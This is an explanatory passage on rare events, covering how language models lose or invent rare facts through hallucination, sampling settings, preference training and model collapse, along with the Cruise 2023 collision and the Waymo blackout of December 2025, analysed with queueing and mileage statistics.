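A kind with probability p appears exactly once in N records with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Dividing by N and summing over all kinds gives the expected share of records whose kind appears only once, Σp(1 − p)^(N−1). The probability that the next record is of a new kind is Σp(1 − p)^N. The two sums are almost equal because only kinds with a small p are likely to be missing from the N records.

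Suppose an airline has 10,000 fault reports, and 300 of them each describe a fault that appears in no other report. If conditions stay the same, about 3% of future reports will describe a fault that is not in the archive. If someone names a specific fault in advance and it has never occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on its rate. Unseen faults can be quite common as a group even when each is very rare.

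### Rare facts and false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this estimate to derive a minimum rate of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This applies to a base model, which has been trained only to imitate text.

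In simplified form, the argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate that about 20% of the birthday statements in fresh text would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model that imitates text faithfully will also state such birthdays about 20% of the time. It has no way to work out the dates, so 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong. The argument uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many never appeared, and the facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

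The full result holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-off facts, N is the number of training examples, and K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the model and the training text in the total probability of all the answers to which the model gives more than a 1/K chance. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if the two totals differed, just rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's training score.

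If s is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. The simple 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large data sets.

The result assumes error-free training text, a single way to write each fact, and facts that follow no pattern. Errors in the text would probably raise the rate of false statements. The assumption about patterns restricts the result much more, because the result then covers arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday but not sums, which a model can work out from the rules of arithmetic without having seen them.

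*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, describes cases where the bound is of little use. Most country capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Book and article references also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

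A model can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers only from a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers. It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The program is badly calibrated in their sense because it declines to answer far more often than the training text does, but this would not bother its users.

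Later training could teach chatbots to decline questions, but most popular tests give no credit for declining. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. When they told four leading models of late 2025 that a correct answer would earn 1 point and an error would lose 3, all four scored below zero, which is the score they would have received for declining every question.

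In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between one-off facts and false statements. They used 10,000 statements about films to train very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models' miscalibration also rose, which is why the share of false statements could stay well below 100% without breaking the lower bound.

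Researchers trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training reduced false statements by about 40% in a model called T5-Small. The same kind of late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, but repetition at the start of training reduced their false statements by 8% to 10%.

Miao and Kearns think repetition reduces false statements by shifting probability towards well-learned facts and away from the uncertain tail, where true rare facts and plausible falsehoods look alike. If so, the model makes fewer false statements partly because it makes fewer rare statements of any kind. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work that finds a similar trade-off for broad classes of languages: any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or miss some valid output.

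### Low temperature and top-p sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or part of a word), and separate software then picks one. Two common settings change these probabilities before the software picks.

Temperature sampling raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the likely words. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely words, using as few as it takes for their probabilities to add up to at least a chosen total, and drops the rest.

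Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The flight was late because of", and for simplicity it has only five possible endings.

| Ending | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 60% | 78.6% | 44.3% | 60.6% |
| A technical fault | 30% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 30.3% |
| A strike | 9% | 1.8% | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| A drone | 0.9% | 0.018% | 5.4% | 0% |
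| Volcanic ash | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 1.8% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, volcanic ash drops from one sentence in 1,000 to about one in 460,000. Top-p sampling removes both volcanic ash and the drone completely, while barely changing the odds of the common endings. Someone who checked a few dozen outputs would not notice the loss.

Low temperatures and top-p sampling remove more rare cases as texts get longer. If an unusual story needs three choices that each have a 10% chance against a single alternative, the model produces it about once in 1,000 attempts at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each choice has only about a 1.2% chance, and the story appears less than twice in a million attempts. If top-p sampling drops 2% of the probability at each word on average, the model can no longer produce about 87% of the 100-word texts it would otherwise write.

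These settings are useful because the unlikely words include many mistakes, and a single odd word can make the rest of a text go wrong. They don't change the model itself, so someone who wants rare cases can turn them off, if the provider allows it, and accept more nonsense.

### Raters who prefer typical answers

Developers further train most chatbots by having people compare answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), raters systematically prefer familiar, typical text to novel alternatives. This typicality bias contributes to mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same few common answers.

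Even a mild bias among raters towards typical answers can make a model's rare answers rarer. A standard training objective is the average reward from raters minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Its best solution multiplies each answer's original probability p by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose several answers are equally good, but raters in effect add α × ln p to the reward, which favours typical answers. The multiplier becomes p^(α/β), and the new probabilities are proportional to p^(1 + α/β).

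If α equals β, the new probabilities are proportional to p², as they would be at a temperature of 0.5. Volcanic ash again drops to about one in 460,000, but this time the change is in the model itself. In this idealised case, a temperature of 2 would reverse it. Raters of a real chatbot have many other preferences, and no single setting will undo the effects of them all.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises a study by Liu that traced the loss of variety to training on comparisons between answers. Training on example answers preserved variety, but direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on comparisons, reduced it. After such training, the model's repeated answers all meant the same thing for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test.

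That range should be interpreted with care because TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and many of its questions should get the same answer every time. Fiction is a clearer case because there is no correct name for a character. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* notes that models still use some names disproportionately often, such as "Elara" in the case of Google's Gemma models. It also cites research in which the prompt explained more of the differences in originality than the model did.

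Human raters may not be the only cause of lost variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial language whose true variety was known. Most of these models produced less variety than the language has, although no human had rated anything. Some of those with the least training data produced more than the language has.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found strong shared preferences in choices that should have varied. Most models favoured the option labelled C, whatever it contained, and across models "Maybe" was the favourite among "Yes", "No" and "Maybe". The study doesn't establish that preference training caused this pattern, but it suggests that using several models may not produce a varied set of cases, since they may all favour the same options.

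The simplest proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks the model for, say, five answers with a probability for each, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists others that change the training. Spectrum Tuning trains on varied valid answers, DivPO keeps rare, high-quality answers when selecting training examples, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

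These methods may bring back unusual answers, but the probabilities stated for rare events deserve little trust. When a chatbot gives a scenario a 1% chance, the tournaments show that there is hardly any evidence that this kind of forecast is accurate.

### Training on generated data

A generative model's loss of rare cases can accumulate if its output becomes training data for the next model, which may happen when developers collect text from a web that AI has partly written. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Early on, models lose information about the tails of the data distribution. Later, their output may have little variety and hardly resemble the original data.

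Generative models can lose rare cases through chance alone. If a category has a probability of 0.001, the chance that a sample of 1,000 records misses it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. If the next model simply copies the frequencies in that sample, it gives the missing category a probability of zero, and neither it nor any model trained only on its output can produce the category again. A neural network might still give the category a small probability by generalising from similar cases.

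A category that survives the first round can still disappear in the next. Each record leads on average to one record in the next sample, so the category behaves like a cascade with a branching number of 1, which always dies out eventually. The chance that the category has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten.

Shumailov and colleagues show that a category that starts with probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. Its average share stays at q in every round, but the process stops only when one category fills the whole sample, so the category must have probability q of being the one that remains. A category with q = 0.001 is therefore lost 99.9% of the time. They also prove that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples shrinks to a point.

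They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using text from Wikipedia:

1. They trained the model on the real text.
2. They had it continue every passage in the data set, which gave an artificial data set of the same size.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the artificial text and repeated the process for nine generations.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model trained on real text scored 34 on real test passages, and later generations did worse by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the real data at every generation, performance got only slightly worse.

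Later generations of the model mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as the theory predicts. But they also produced some text that the first model would almost never have generated. The distribution of outputs therefore still had a tail, but the tail increasingly contained errors instead of real rare cases. A check that measured only the variety of the outputs could easily miss this change.

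The experiment was also harsher than it had to be. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so removes rare ones even before any retraining. Their model had 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the standard loop as one in which each model learns only from the output of the one before. A developer who still has the real data has no reason to train models this way.

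### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that models collapse because each generation's output replaces the real data, and that adding that output to the real data instead keeps errors limited.

Suppose each generation estimates an average from n records and then generates n new records around its estimate. If the new records replace the old ones, random error in each generation adds σ²/n to the expected squared error of the estimate, where σ is the standard deviation of the records. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first.

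If the records accumulate instead, the g-th batch is only 1/g of the total, so it moves the average by only 1/g of its own error. The expected squared error is then σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), where the sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. Accumulation also prevents the complete loss of any rare category that appeared in the real data, because its records stay in the training set, but it cannot restore a category that the real data lacked.

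Dohmatob and colleagues argue that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the training set grows, an effect they call strong model collapse. Suppose 10% of the training data come from a generator that never produces a category whose true frequency is 0.1%. The category's share of the training data settles at 0.09%, and collecting a thousand times as much data in the same proportions doesn't change that. If 90% of the data are synthetic, it settles at 0.01%.

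The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues focus on errors that grow without limit, and Dohmatob and colleagues on errors that stop shrinking, so both can be right about the same model. For rare cases, the size of the remaining error matters. If a case's frequency fell from 0.1% to 0.09%, the change would rarely matter, but a fall to 0.01% often would.

According to the research summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), whether training remains stable depends on how good the first model was, how much real data the developer keeps and how the size of the training set changes.

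### Filtering the synthetic data

Developers usually filter synthetic data before training on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight-line relation to data. A verifier, which may be a person or a better model, rejects poor synthetic examples. Retraining on the rest can improve a model in the short term instead of degrading it. The result depends on the number of synthetic examples, the verifier's strictness and the verifier's bias.

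That bias is especially dangerous for rare cases because an unusual example can look like a mistake. If a verifier accepts 80% of ordinary examples but only 40% of those in a rare category, the category's share roughly halves every round. A share of one in 1,000 falls to about one in a million after ten rounds, even with unlimited data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result consistent with this, that biased selection can speed up collapse.

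A verifier can also help preserve rare cases if it has information that the generator lacks. A program that checks whether a chemical formula is possible will accept a strange but valid formula as readily as a familiar one, while a human reader or a second language model that judges by plausibility will probably favor the familiar one.

### Imagining scenarios and filling gaps in data

People who ask a model for new scenarios want it to go beyond its training data, but that is also when it makes things up. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study this problem for scientific discoveries. A model's new statements, true and false, both come from the probability it assigns to statements it has not seen. If a fraction γ of its plausible new statements are true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood.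 That is one discovery for every falsehood at γ = 50%, and one for every nine at γ = 10%.

In experiments on new materials and DNA sequences, models whose training data contained more one-off facts made more discoveries. So the one-off facts that Kalai and colleagues link to false statements also seem to be a source of new ideas. The experiments don't cover disasters or accidents, but the same reasoning suggests that a useful list of scenarios will include some absurd ones. If every scenario is sensible, the model has probably stayed close to familiar cases.

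The Good-Turing estimate also gives a rough test of when to stop generating scenarios. If a user generates 500 scenarios, groups together those that describe the same event, and finds that 10 events appear only once, the next scenario has about a 2% chance of describing a new event. This estimate applies only to the model's output under the current settings and prompt, so a low figure is not evidence that the list covers what could happen in the world.

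Naming a rare condition in the prompt works better than waiting for it to appear in the model's output. A model that gives volcanic ash as the cause of one late flight in 1,000 can write about ash every time if the prompt mentions it. But the user must first think of volcanic ash, and must find its true frequency elsewhere. Where the laws of the system are known, a simulator can add information that the records lack, such as the extra storms from rare-event sampling or the simulated scenes that developers use to train driverless cars.

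Filling gaps in data with generated records carries a further risk, because analysts can mistake those records for evidence. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, none of whom had a certain complication. By the rule of three, the complication could still affect up to 0.3% of patients. A model trained on those records might generate a million artificial patients, none with the complication. An analyst who applied the same rule to the artificial patients would conclude that the complication affects at most three people in a million, even though the artificial records add no information about how common it is.

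## Driverless taxis in situations nobody had planned for

A language model can leave out a rare case without anyone noticing, but a driverless taxi that meets one on the road has to respond somehow. For unclear situations, developers therefore program cautious fallbacks, such as pulling over or stopping to ask a person for advice. In two San Francisco incidents, these fallbacks caused much of the harm. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman about 6 metres (20 feet) while pulling over. In December 2025, cars from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for remote staff to answer.

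### The Cruise collision

Cruise (2024) gave California's regulators two reports on the 2023 collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company behaved afterwards, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what happened inside the software. Both firms worked for Cruise. In a commentary, the law centre Stanford CIS (2024) points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted.

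On the evening of 2 October, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light. A woman was crossing the street ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She had walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

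The Cruise software had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the car's own route. This is usually enough, because most events in the next lane don't affect the car. The software did not check whether the Nissan might hit her, so it could not allow for where she might land.

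As she tumbled, the software repeatedly lost track of her. It still detected something in the road ahead, and it began to brake and steer a quarter of a second before the impact. The braking slowed the car only from about 31 to 30 km/h.

Exponent estimates that a driver surprised at night takes 2 to 3 seconds to react and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed. The total of 3.1 to 4.2 seconds is more than the 2.9 seconds available, so a careful human driver would probably have hit her too.

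A computer can react faster. Exponent calculated that a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to react after the Nissan struck her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's other conclusion, that the car might have hit her even if the software had reacted to the first collision.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

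After the impact, the car did something that an attentive human driver would not have done. Each step followed a rule that makes sense in more ordinary collisions:

1. **Locating the impact.** The software worked out which side of the car had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. This works if the object stays in view. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, picked up only her raised leg. The leg was pointing towards the next lane, and the software recorded a side impact.
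2. **Choosing a response.** A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For this side impact, the software chose to pull over in the outermost lane, which gets a car out of traffic after a minor collision.
3. **Checking the position.** The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. However, its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.
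4. **Pulling over.** The car had stood still for less than a tenth of a second. It moved off again, reached about 12 km/h and dragged the woman with it.
5. **Stopping for good.** The left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never tracked them as an object. The damaging error was misjudging her location. The software's failure to keep identifying her as a person did not change its response, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as if it were a person.

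Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as designed, but the design did not fit the situation. The same poor tracking delayed the braking and caused the system to get the location of the impact wrong, so the collision response was not an independent safeguard against a failure to detect her in time.

Learned models were only part of the problem. Cruise used deep learning to predict how other road users would move, and an unusual view of a person on the ground is the kind of input such systems handle badly. But the map error and the decision to pull over after a side impact look like failures of ordinary automation. A simple rule to stay put after any contact with a possible person, until someone had checked the scene, would have prevented the dragging however badly the learned models performed. The rule would also have left cars blocking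 traffic after minor bumps, which is presumably why Cruise programmed more than one response.

In its report, Quinn Emanuel blames people for much of what followed. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the collision, but poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three of the meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, and it calls the result a "self-inflicted wound". The state suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the collision, and the company eventually closed its service.

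### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had prepared its cars to handle a dark signal at a single intersection. They were supposed to treat it as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. In some cases a car also sent a request for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go.

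Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that traffic signals failed from noon onwards without causing its cars notable trouble. At about 5 pm, its cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections until staff answered. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

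A request that seems harmless from one car can overwhelm a support team when a whole fleet makes it. Suppose that 800 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for confirmation at one signal in ten. Staff would receive 40 requests a minute, or 80 if crowded, confusing intersections led the cars to ask twice as often. Even at the higher rate, a trial fleet of 20 cars would have sent only 2 requests a minute, too few for anyone to notice a problem.

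### How the queue saturates

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car. Invented numbers can still show how a backlog forms. Suppose the staff can clear 60 requests a minute, and requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute.

Let W be the average time, in minutes, from a request to the end of its handling, and let L be the average number of requests in the system. A new request has to wait for the L requests ahead of it and then for its own answer, so W = (L + 1)/60. L also equals λW, the number of requests that arrive during the time one of them spends in the system. Putting the second equation into the first gives

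W = 1/(60 − λ)

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 seconds |
| 54 | 10 seconds |
| 59 | 1 minute |
| 90 | No stable average, because the queue grows by 30 a minute |

Raising the arrivals by 80%, from 30 to 54, adds only 8 seconds to the average response time, but a further 9% rise, to 59, adds 50 seconds. A manager watching that average would therefore see little change until the team was almost at its limit.

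The formula treats the staff as one very fast worker, but a real team has many slower ones. If 60 people each take an average of a minute per request, the wait before somebody picks up a request still rises from about 3 seconds at 54 arrivals a minute to about 51 seconds at 59.

If requests arrive at 90 a minute, 600 are waiting after 20 minutes, and a car that sends a request at that point will wait 10 minutes. If arrivals then dropped back to 54 a minute, the staff would still need 100 minutes to clear the backlog. Backlogs like this also prolong cloud outages.

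Extra staff help a great deal when requests are close to the limit of what staff can handle, but much less when they exceed it. Raising capacity from 60 to 66 requests a minute cuts the average response time from a minute to about 9 seconds when 59 requests arrive each minute. If 90 arrive each minute, the queue still grows by 24 requests a minute. In a very large outage, it is better to stop the cars from sending requests.

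Stopped cars can also create more work for staff. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary on the blackout, law professor Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests that staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. This resembles a cascade, since one stopped car can cause another to stop, but most of the requests had the same cause, the dark traffic signals.

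### Blocked streets and telephone queues

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The SFCTA counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

The SFCTA's own summary of the hearing counts each stop as a separate car and reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. Waymo says its count includes stops for ordinary congestion, but the count does not show how long the cars stood still, and Waymo declined to tell the city. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so.

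*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes that staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

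Three incidents affected the fire department. A Waymo car was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation, and they had to move it. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown, although the city had already messaged the companies to avoid the area. The filing does not report whether the delays made anyone's injuries worse.

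The queue for Waymo's cars was overloaded, and so was the telephone line that emergency services used to get the cars moved. Dispatchers called the line 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the car in Chinatown, according to Mass Transit (2026).

City reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Some passengers were still finishing trips, and the cars had to pull over or return to their depots through the same dark intersections.

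Waymo caused only part of the disruption. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the city says the large majority did not involve driverless cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that trains and trams also ran a reduced service. The transportation agency concedes that it often cannot separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the blackout.

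### Lost contact or too few staff

Some experts suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks and disconnected the cars from remote staff. In a LightSource article, a Waymo spokesperson seemed to confirm that poor local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. The company's later filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention connectivity. Both explanations could be true, but nobody has published figures showing how much each contributed.

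More staff can shorten a queue, but they cannot help a car that has no connection. If an earthquake brought down the mobile network, each car would need to move out of the way without their help.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits the queue explanation, because the driving software could handle dark signals but the company had too few people to answer the cars' requests. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been on duty and working only on the blackout, each would have had about 12 cars to look after.

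Waymo has since changed its software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more information and reduces their requests, and has added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Marking a region reduces the number of requests entering the queue instead of increasing the queue's capacity. The company has also trained more people for the emergency line.

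These changes should help in another blackout, but not necessarily with other causes of gridlock. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Neither this nor the December blackout was a black swan. The fireworks are held every year, and the city says that during an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo without getting an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

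Koopman argues that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports his view and that of Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote operations. San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city, with requirements that increase with fleet size.

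### What 275 million miles can prove

Waymo answers its critics partly by pointing to its crash record, but the rarer a type of crash is, the more miles are needed to compare its rate with that of human drivers. RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

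If one person dies, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.74, and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

In February 2026 Waymo reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the upper bound on the death rate would still have been about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate in RAND's calculation. Deaths are too rare for that distance to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous than human drivers.

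The total has grown quickly since. Late in 2026 Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities and about 500,000 paid trips a week, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. If each trip involves 5 miles of driving, the fleet covers 2.5 million miles a week and adds 75 million to the total in 30 weeks. By this rough estimate, Waymo passed RAND's 275 million miles around the autumn of 2026.

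Less severe crashes can be tested for sooner because they are more common. If one kind of crash is a hundred times as common as a fatal one, a hundredth of the distance is enough. At the March 2026 hearing, a Waymo representative claimed that its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. This is the company's own figure, and such comparisons depend on finding human drivers who face similar roads and traffic, but the claimed difference is large enough that a moderate error in the comparison would not erase it. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which also found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, while causing new trouble for emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

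Cruise's record shows how little a shorter distance can prove. The collision of October 2023 was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles. Just before the collision, the rule of three would still have allowed a rate as high as one such injury every 1.7 million miles.

Past miles are also weaker evidence of safety in new conditions. Millions of safe miles on city streets, for example, are weak evidence of how a driverless taxi will handle roadworks at freeway speed. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101.

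### Safe on average and stuck all at once

Waymo's crash figures could stay good despite its poor performance in the blackout because they are averages over all its driving, and the blackout was a tiny part of that. If all 829 cars had driven 100 miles that day, they would have covered about 83,000 miles, or 0.04% of Waymo's 200 million. A crash rate 50 times the usual rate on those miles would have raised the overall average by only 2%.

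The blackout caused harm that crash statistics do not include. They leave out a car that stands at an intersection for an hour without crashing, and an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a car blocked it. A company's crash rate can therefore fall every year while its growing fleet becomes a bigger problem in emergencies.

An average also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose a city has 800 taxis with human drivers, and each gets stuck for an hour on one day in 100, independently of the others. On a typical day about 8 get stuck, and a day with 30 would practically never happen. Now suppose that 800 driverless taxis share a weakness that strands all of them on one day in 100 and none on the rest. The average is still 8 a day, but on the bad day the city has 800 stuck taxis to clear.

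A blackout confuses human drivers too, so their failures are not fully independent. But they do not all follow the same procedure or wait for the same remote team. Each can wave another driver through, mount a kerb for a fire engine or decide to go. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, which is an advantage on ordinary days because one correction improves every car, but it also means that one unsuitable rule affects them all at the same time.

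When a driverless taxi cannot tell whether an intersection is safe, its fallback is to stop. This is usually sensible for a single car and delays other drivers by a minute, but hundreds of cars stopping in the same part of a city can block the streets. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't carry the industry's label for cars that can reach a safe state without human help.

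### Generated driving scenes

Waymo prepares its driving software for rare situations mainly by running it through simulations of them. In February 2026 the company introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates artificial driving scenes. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, which include things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. A simulator trained only on the company's own drives would have little data on tornadoes or elephants, both of which appear in Waymo's examples.

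The driving software needs more than realistic pictures, because the cars also rely on lidar. Waymo therefore trained the model further so that it generates matching camera images and lidar measurements. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can replay a real trip and make the car act differently, for example by going ahead where it had originally given way. The model generates what the sensors would have recorded on the new route.
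- **Layout.** They can change the roads and traffic signals, and place other road users wherever they like.
- **Written instructions.** They can ask for snow on a tropical street, a flooded cul-de-sac or a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data. Waymo considers this the most factual method because the scene comes from real footage.

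Written instructions have the same limit as a prompt to a chatbot, since somebody must first think of the rare case.

It is much less clear whether practice in generated scenes makes the cars safer on real roads. Waymo says this practice prepares the software for rare situations, but gives no measurements in its announcement. A convincing test would resemble the experiment with strong storms and FourCastNet. Engineers could train two copies of the driving software, give only one of them generated scenes of, say, flooded streets, and compare the copies on recordings of real floods.

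The weather models learned about cyclones in one ocean from cyclones in another, so driving software may also learn to avoid a strange object from scenes that are only roughly like the real one. The main danger is that the generated sensor data are wrong in a consistent way. If real floodwater reflects lidar differently from generated floodwater, the software could learn to recognise the wrong signal, and a test in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake.

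Scenes of this kind would have only partly guarded against the two San Francisco incidents. Simulating a pedestrian falling in front of a Cruise car might have exposed the car's failure to anticipate the second collision. To reproduce the dragging, engineers would also have had to simulate the moment of contact, an accurate lidar view of a person lying against the bumper and the mislabelled map.

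The problem in the blackout would have been harder to find this way, because a simulated Waymo car at one dark intersection would probably have crossed safely, or requested confirmation and received it promptly. The staff shortage appears only in a simulation that includes hundreds of cars and the people answering their requests. Such a simulation doesn't need realistic images, and even the simple queue formula would have shown that requests could exceed what the staff could handle.

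## Automated trading and the crashes of 2010 and 2025

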